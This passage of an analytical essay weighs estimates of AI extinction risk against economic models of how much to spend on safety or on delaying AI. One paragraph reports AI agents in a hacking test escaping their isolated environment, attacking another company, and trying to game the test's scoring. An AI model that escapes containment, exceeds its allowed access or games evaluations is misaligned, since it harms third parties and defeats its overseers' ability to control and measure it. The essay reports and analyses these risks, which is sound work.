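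A chance of 1 in 1,000 is a fair estimate of how often careful experts are wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. They were working with well-tested physics and had exploded similar bombs before. Arguments that AI is safe rely on much less certain premises about machines that nobody has built, and several confident forecasts about the limits of AI have already failed. It would be hard to justify more than 99.9% confidence in any of these arguments.

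None of this shows that the risk is high. If an argument for safety has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, that chance adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the overall probability of catastrophe, and it adds that much only if catastrophe is certain whenever the argument fails. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If a proof that a bridge will stand contains an error, the bridge will probably stand anyway. The sceptic therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the risk without the argument, and people disagree about that estimate.

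The formula also lowers high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of extinction, as Soares's case roughly does. A reader who thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, should arrive at about 19%, which is still alarming.

### Incidents and safety ratings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could game it. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

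The incident is evidence for the early steps in Carlsmith's argument, because capable systems cooperated to pursue a score by means their developers had not intended. Suppose such an incident is twice as likely if safe AI is very hard to build as it would be otherwise. Carlsmith's 40% for that claim should then rise to about 57%, and his total from 5.1% to 7.3%. The factor of two is a guess, and should perhaps be smaller, because the agents were in a test that told them to hack. The incident provides little evidence about whether AI could disempower humanity, or whether people would die if it did, because breaking into a company is a very small part of either.

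Developers' own safety ratings are similarly limited. Companies test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon, and rate the danger accordingly. A high rating means the model could do serious damage if it, or someone using it, tried. It does not give the probability of such an attempt or of extinction. A low rating applies only to the model and abilities tested, and the next model may be much more capable.

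The companies also have an interest in the result, since a high rating may delay a product and a low one may help to sell it. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the Brookhaven accelerator to help judge its safety well before anyone switched it on. The case for outside testers is stronger for AI, because the Brookhaven physicists at least had a well-tested theory that predicted no danger.

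## How much spending the risk would justify

Several economists and philosophers have tried to work out from estimates of the risk how much to spend on reducing it. Three studies arrive at large budgets without relying on the value of lives in the distant future. These budgets range from about $40 billion a year for the United States to more than a tenth of all consumption. They differ mostly because the studies use different assumptions about how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

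### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the American government should pay for ten years of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their probabilities for the next century from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

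Five billion people are at least five-ninths of the world's population. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, each has at least a 5/9 × 1.85% = 1.03% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the decade. Some will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%.

Ord's figure for AI covers any existential catastrophe, so it may overstate the chance of five billion deaths. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than ten years away.

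The package includes vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to search wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. These items cost about $320 billion, and Shulman and Thornley allow $400 billion. Roughly $300 billion of this is for pandemics and at most $10 billion, or 3% of the total, is for AI, so the result is mainly about pandemic policy.

They assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

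- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year, as if the government paid everything at the start and got the benefit only after ten years, reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Counting only them gives $517 billion.

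Both totals exceed $400 billion, even with a deliberately unfavourable value of life and discount rate. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, that reduction would be worth about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points is harder to defend. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 points, so it would not be worth its cost if the true reduction were half their estimate.

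A separate argument for the pandemic measures does not depend on this number. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. No AI disaster has occurred that could support a similar calculation, but the AI measures are much cheaper. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

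### Why Shulman and Thornley leave out the distant future

Longtermists often argue for preventing extinction because it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because if the loss is large enough, even a minuscule reduction in risk justifies extreme sacrifices by people alive today. The argument could justify a government paying researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, building sealed underground colonies to restart civilisation, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would soon remove such a government, so a democracy cannot base its policy on the argument.

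They think longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, because the most effective measures already pass it and later measures add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, and so would a detection network that halves the second. But once one of these measures is in place, adding the other reduces the risk by only 0.25 points.

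Governments could still pay for some things that mainly benefit the future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for this, $1.65 billion a year would be available for refuges where a few survivors could rebuild.

The longtermist argument would justify too much spending. That is a good objection to using it as the sole guide to public spending, but its premise about future generations could still be true. A government could also give future people some weight, but not overwhelming weight. The claim that spending guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce risk nearly as much as longtermist spending depends on how quickly the returns diminish, which Shulman and Thornley illustrate but do not measure.

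### Jones's formula

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it less dangerous.

A person with income y consumes c and spends x on reducing the risk, so c + x = y. At the end of the period, extinction occurs with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V, discounted to the present. They choose x to maximise

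u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V,

where u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consuming c. At the best x, one more dollar does equally good work in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by c × u′(c), and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives

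s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum, so 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. The formula then gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

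This is Parson's rule for the best budget, a × P × L, expressed as a share of consumption. For 340 million Americans, the budget is 0.01 × 1% × $3.4 quadrillion, or $340 billion. The 180 is measured in years, so the 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption. Spread over ten years, the spending comes to $34 billion a year, or a little under 0.2% of consumption.

### The full model

The simple formula treats effectiveness as a constant, but it should change as spending rises. Jones therefore specifies how the risk falls:

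δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx).

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the largest share of it that spending can remove is φ, and α determines how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The value of life falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and because Jones discounts the future.

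With these numbers, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best budget falls to 8.3% of GDP a year if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if the initial risk is 1% but only a fifth of it can be removed.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. Each run finds the best budget for someone who knows the true values. A government has to choose one budget without knowing them, so the average is not quite a recommendation.

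### When the model gives a budget of zero

People should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. In Jones's model, with income set to 1, the value of the benefit from the first dollar is

α × φ × δ₀ × V.

In the baseline, α is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93, φ is 0.5 and V is about 122, so the first dollar returns 423 × δ₀. At a risk of 1%, this is $4.23. It falls to $1 at a risk of about 0.24%, and below that the best budget is zero. Jones's approximations round α down to 5, which raises this threshold to 0.33%. The superforecasters' median risk of 0.38% for the whole period to 2100 is about 0.05% per decade, so someone who accepted it would spend nothing in this model.

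A more serious problem is that the March 2025 version of the model seems to count only a tenth of the cost. It measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income. Paying 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income. In the model, removing all the removable risk is worth only about 0.6 of a year's income, and the spending removes just two-thirds of that risk, so it costs far more than it is worth.

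If one counts all ten years of the cost, the first dollar spent in the baseline case returns only 42 cents, so the best budget is zero. The risk over ten years would have to be about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile.

| Change to the baseline | Best budget in Jones's model (% of GDP a year) | Return on the first dollar in Jones's model | Return if all ten years of cost count |
|---|---|---|---|
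| None | 15.8 | $4.23 | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | $2.12 | $0.21 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | $8.46 | $0.85 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | $1.69 | $0.17 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | $9.83 | $0.98 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | $6.35 | $0.63 |

So Jones's baseline does not support spending 15.8% of GDP, or even 1%. Safety spending could still be worthwhile, because the baseline also assumes that money reduces the risk very little. Jones assumes that spending a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. At the same rate, $30 billion would remove about 0.04% of the risk, but the $30 billion programme in the worked example needs to remove 0.09% to break even.

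In the model, the hundredth billion dollars is also almost as useful as the first, which is unlikely in a field that has received little money. Jones's simple formula gives a very different answer for small budgets. If effectiveness stays at 0.01, doubling any budget lowers the risk by about 0.7% of its previous level. Raising spending from $100 million to $200 million a year for ten years would cost an extra $1 billion and be worth about $235 billion to Americans. Both calculations start with a 1% risk and a $10 million value of life, but they differ in how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk.

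Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley include brain emulations. If the chance that a human emulation arrives within ten years is 1%, then even on Jones's accounting, a fund devoted to this risk would break even only if extinction followed in at least 24% of cases. If all ten years of cost are counted, the fund would fall short even if extinction were certain to follow. To be justified, spending on emulation safety this decade would have to be much more effective than Jones's baseline, or also reduce other dangers, as better computer security would.

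### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also supports his case by comparing AI risk with COVID-19. In 2020, Americans cut their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, losing nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 0.3% chance of death is worth $30,000, far more than the $3,400 a person would lose by giving up 4% of an average income of $85,000. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that people would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them.

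Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The deaths also occurred despite the precautions, so the benefit of the precautions was the further deaths they prevented, which the 0.3% does not measure. People who stayed at home reduced their own risk immediately, in a way they understood, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research lowers everyone's risk by an imperceptible amount, if the research works at all. The pandemic is good evidence that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a small chance of death, but it is almost no help in estimating how much risk a safety budget would remove.

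### The price of removing all the risk

Growiec and Prettner reach an even larger figure in a different scenario, where AI has just taken over and the economy is about to grow by 5% to 40% a year. A benevolent planner can give up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever, to make extinction impossible. In their lowest-risk case for sudden extinction, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies immediately and another 1% chance that everyone dies 50 years later. They conclude the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year. In their table, the share is 12% when both growth and the discount rate are 5%, and 25% when growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%.

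These figures assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. For an immediate risk p, the share of consumption the planner would pay is then

1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g ÷ ρ)),

where g is the growth rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare, and C is today's consumption divided by the level at which being alive is no better than being dead. The published results imply that C is about 47,000. If people now consume $47,000 a year, someone living on $2 a year would still be better off alive than dead. Raising the minimum to $1,000 a year would reduce the planner's payment from 12% to about 5%.

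Growth matters just as much in the faster scenarios. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, g ÷ ρ is 10, nearly as large as ln C, which is 10.8. Almost half of what the planner is protecting is therefore wealth that does not exist yet. The planner also values this wealth as if one person would live to enjoy it forever. People now alive could expect to enjoy only a small part of it unless AI made their lives extremely long.

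Growiec and Prettner say that the planner would pay 10% of consumption even on the very low estimates of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who dismisses the danger. But their calculation starts after a takeover has already happened. They illustrate LeCun's view with a 50% chance that such an AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes over, so a takeover has a 1 in 200 chance. Someone deciding before a takeover should therefore pay about 1/200 as much, or 0.06% of consumption, which is still around $12 billion a year for the United States.

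More importantly, 12% of consumption is the most the planner would pay to remove all the risk. That does not justify spending 12% on research that might remove a little of it. Setting a budget also requires an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### What safety spending buys

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to model the effect of safety research. It measures the amount of safety research by the computing power used. The paper describes an AI company that initially uses 50% of its computers to make its models more capable, 5% to make them safer and 45% to serve customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, so early work is especially valuable.

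Gan takes the initial risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which the company has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI over 18 months. If the company moves enough computers from customers to safety, mostly early on, that customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received, the chance falls to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

These results depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan chose its productivity so that an initial 12-month pause, with safety work continuing, would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a figure that also comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement. In the scenario, half of safety progress requires no dedicated computers, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario and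 does not claim to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

| Study | Cost | Assumed effect on the risk | Source of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion over ten years | Falls by 0.1 points, from 1.85% to 1.75% | Judgement |
| Jones, baseline | One year's GDP | Falls by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75% | Chosen for illustration and varied in simulations |
| Growiec and Prettner | At least 10% of consumption, forever | Falls to zero | Part of the question |
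| Gan | 11.5% of customers' services over 18 months | Falls from 75% to 51% | Fitted to a scenario |

The table mixes different catastrophes, since losing control of AI could happen without killing anyone, but its estimates of effectiveness clearly differ. In Jones's baseline, a society gives up a year's GDP to remove a quarter of the risk. The company Gan describes removes about a third of the risk by slightly worsening its service for a year and a half.

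Researchers could test parts of these assumptions, for example by recording how much work it takes to make a model stop deceiving its testers and whether the improvement persists in the next model. The results would help a funder choose between two research programmes, but someone would still have to judge how much reducing deception in today's models lowers the chance of extinction. Safety work may also make AI more capable, which would offset some of the benefit.

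### Actual spending

The available totals for AI safety spending are small and old. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of about $50 million for the same year and 400 people working on the problem in 2022. Shulman and Thornley put spending at less than $100 million a year.

According to more recent Anthropic figures cited by Gan, safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. If a company spends more than $1 billion a year on research computing, 6% of that exceeds the estimated world total for 2020, so the old figures are probably much too low. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI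 researcher, and colleagues called for spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

How far spending falls short therefore depends on which argument one accepts. Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $1 billion a year for AI, a level the world would already have reached if spending had grown tenfold since they wrote. Jones's simple formula gives $34 billion a year for the United States alone, still far above any of these figures. But that result depends on an effectiveness of 0.01. If the true value were 0.0003, the formula would give about $1 billion a year.

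### Rivals and agreements

More money for safety may achieve little if companies respond by developing AI faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. This risk lasts until safety catches up, even if the firms pause development.

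Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable because a firm would rather wait than lose everything. In between, both racing and waiting are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety makes waiting more attractive, so safety research could reduce the danger directly and also make firms more willing to slow down, a benefit the spending studies leave out. But racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, so a larger research budget would not be enough to stop it in that case.

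The firms in this model also care only about their own profits. A disaster that killed eight billion people would cost each firm no more than the value of its business, so firms may race at a level of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh find that cooperation is harder when firms can hide their latest AI models, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Spending on inspections might therefore do more good than spending the same amount on research. Their model cannot be used to estimate how much good either would do, because it does not include the cost of safety.

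Extra safety research also needs computers, which can come from capability research or from services for paying customers. Taking them from capability research delays better AI but gives safety research more time. In Gan's model, this costs less than taking them from customer services if customers could not use many of the computers freed once capability research is finished, or if capability research takes more than about 64% of the company's computing. In one company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of computing costs were outside services for paying customers, so on Gan's reading some of the computers should come from capability research.

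A slowdown by competing countries might reduce the risk far more than any of the research budgets above. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months while continuing its safety research, and 27% if both pause. The follower's cooperation makes little difference during that year, but a longer pause depends on it, because after 12 months the follower would overtake a leader that had paused alone.

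## When mitigation means giving up benefits

The $30 billion programme in the worked example costs each American $88. Slowing down a technology might reduce the risk by much more, but most of the sacrifice would be lost benefits, which don't appear in any budget. A delay means losing what the technology would have provided in the meantime, and giving it up means losing everything it would ever have provided. The premise that mitigation requires little sacrifice may therefore be true of research but false of a delay.

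### The great downside dilemma

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, introduces the problem with a game of Russian roulette. The player puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, and pulls the trigger for a million dollars. Baum would refuse and expects most readers would too. But someone who is broke and cannot afford to treat an illness has less to lose and more to gain.

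Suppose a game pays $1 million but carries a one-in-six chance of death. A patient has a 50% chance of dying this year unless she can pay $1 million for a cure that is certain to work. Playing raises her chance of survival from 50% to about 83%. For a healthy person, playing lowers it from nearly 100% to about 83%. The acceptable risk depends on what will happen to the player if she refuses to play.

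Baum calls the choice a great downside dilemma when civilisation is at stake. In one of his examples, an advanced AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else, such as nuclear war. If a successful AI would remove all the other threats, launching it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%.

This assumes that the only choices are to launch now or never. Suppose the 60% risk is spread evenly over a century, and ten years of safety research would halve the risk from AI to 25%. Humanity then has a 91% chance of surviving those ten years and a 75% chance of surviving the launch, or 68% overall. Launching now gives it a 50% chance, so waiting is much better, even in a very dangerous world.

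Baum does not say how much risk would be acceptable, but he suggests that people could make dangerous technologies less tempting by improving the world in other ways, such as reducing poverty and greenhouse gas emissions. He is also willing to accept a great deal of suffering to avoid a catastrophe. His other main example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were already struggling to survive. Baum thinks it may be best to refuse this technology however painful global warming becomes.

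### Restricting the research behind emulation

Developers can build advanced AI with ordinary computers and software, so Baum asks whether humanity would be willing to sacrifice much of its computing technology to prevent an AI catastrophe. Preventing brain emulation could similarly mean giving up medical benefits, because the microscopes, imaging methods and tracing software that researchers need to copy a brain also help them study brain disease. Since nobody can make a human emulation today, a ban on running them would sacrifice almost nothing now, but a ban on the research that might lead to them would slow neuroscience immediately.

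Suppose restrictions on brain imaging delay a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year. Each year of delay causes as many deaths, on average, as a 1 in 83,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people. If a year's delay removes 1% of the extinction risk from emulations, that risk must be at least 1 in 830 for the restrictions to break even, compared with 1 in 11,300 for the $30 billion programme.

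Restricting the last steps, such as scanning a whole human brain or running the resulting emulation, would therefore be better than restricting the tools. However, restrictions this late would not stop partial emulations from speeding up AI.

### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In one example, running an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year (g) but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone (δ). Jones made up the 1% for illustration. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

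Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) < g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. At first, then, another year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and gains 10%. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they value their lives more highly in dollars. They should stop when v reaches g ÷ δ, which is 10.

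How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a 33% chance of extinction.

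The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. In that case v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher, so society stops after 4.5 years and accepts a risk of about 4%. If γ is 3, society stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

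The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, g ÷ δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

That answer applies to someone with average consumption. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and would want to run even the more dangerous AI for about 5.4 years, at a 10% risk of extinction. The poorer person is like Baum's desperate player. A government that used the average value of life would overrule this person's preference, while one that followed it would impose the risk on everyone else.

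In a second model, society chooses once between using AI, with a one-time risk of extinction, and never using it. AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
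| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when γ is 2 or 3, because satisfaction has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives can justify a larger risk. If each year of life is about equally good, the value of the future is proportional to 1 ÷ (discount rate + death rate). Jones uses a discount rate of 1% after allowing for births, so halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises this value from 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. A 75% chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify a 25% risk of extinction. Faster growth adds a few percentage points.

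The 25% depends heavily on the assumption that lifespans will never increase without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate after 50 years, the same calculation gives about 16%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, an option his model does not include.

Giving more weight to the future can also, surprisingly, raise the acceptable risk. If Jones lowers the discount rate to −0.45%, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption and longer lives rises to 91%, even when γ is 2 or 3. The future is then worth 11 times as much with AI (1 ÷ 0.0005) as without it (1 ÷ 0.0055). Most of that difference comes from people in the distant future, who would be especially likely to find another way to live longer. Without the longer lives, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if γ is 2 and 0.9% if γ is 3.

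### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom considers how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems, and how many of those lives each year of delay would prevent. He nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Civilisation could last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

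Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive, and finds that they should often accept a substantial risk to get superintelligence soon. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI led to treatments that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching AI immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

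(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Most people who want to slow AI down do not want to give it up forever, so Bostrom's timing model is more relevant. People die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before AI and m₁ of about 0.07% after a successful launch. The probability that a launch kills everyone, P, falls at a rate r as safety research advances. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when

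P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (r = 0.105), people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. This takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, they should wait until the risk is about 3.4%, which takes less than four years from 50%. Faster progress therefore means people should wait for a lower risk, but they may reach it sooner.

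*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives the best delay under other assumptions. The table shows the results when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
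| Life after AI is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the last | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A delay of eight to eleven years would be a very cautious policy by AI industry standards. Some readers called the paper "accelerationist", but that label fits its results for low risks better than its results for high ones.

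The best launch date also varies from person to person. By Bostrom's formula, if research removes 10% of the risk a year, someone with ten years left should want to launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving more weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

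Bostrom's more detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can test it directly. In one scenario, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for another year and much less after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the technology quickly and then pause before using it widely.

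*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) favours pausing earlier. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the beginning of a rapid AI takeoff lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, enough to raise a 50% chance of survival to about 56%. The benefit more than doubles if the developer moves its research computers to safety work. A month's pause is worth less the later it comes, and after nearly 16 months it does more harm than good, because people are already living with a dangerous model and new knowledge has little future risk left to prevent. Bostrom could still be right if better models make safety research much more productive, but a developer that waits for that benefit has to be able to stop when stopping is hardest.

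### Replies to Bostrom

The main objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have caused extinction long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the paper's moral view correct, but that it might form part of a more complicated one. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. This is true, but giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to whether they exist.

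Existing people also want more than long and pleasant lives. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model ignores most of their preferences, including what they want for people not yet born. Häggström is 58, so the model implies that he should want AI sooner than most people, but he finds the model's recommendation reckless. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does consider people's concern for living relatives, but says it roughly cancels out because the young care about their parents and the old care about their grandchildren.

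The consent objection is harder to answer by changing the numbers. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would increase her life expectancy, and AI developers would be making a similar decision for billions of people at once. But a majority could vote for a long delay that many of the sick would not survive. Asking for consent would at least show whether people want the bargain that, according to the model, is good for them.

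In the model, a small chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of a small share of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile under his simplest model if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy is the wrong standard for such large risks.

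### A break-even for delay

Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If, for illustration, advanced AI would halve this number, delaying it by a year would mean 31 million more deaths, or 0.37% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If only the deaths of people now alive are counted, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points.

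| Extinction risk without the delay | Share a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median, 2022) | 98% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% has a good case for a year's delay, since a year of concentrated safety work might well remove 4% of that risk. Anyone who agrees with the superforecasters should oppose the delay unless it would remove almost all the risk. Both could still support the $30 billion programme, because it needs a much smaller reduction in risk to break even. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, the 0.37-point reduction that the delay needs is worth about $12.7 trillion, more than 400 times the programme's cost.

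The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill people of all ages. If each person AI saved gained ten years, while the average person would lose 40 in an extinction, the break-even would fall to about 0.09 points. But if AI made the old as healthy as the young, they would gain as many years as anyone else and the break-even would return to 0.37. It would be higher still if AI also made people much richer or happier.

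Halving deaths is an optimistic assumption, since Bostrom expects new treatments to need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. A delay could still lead to more deaths by postponing those trials. But narrower AI systems might discover many of the same drugs, in which case delaying the most capable systems would cause far fewer than 31 million deaths a year.

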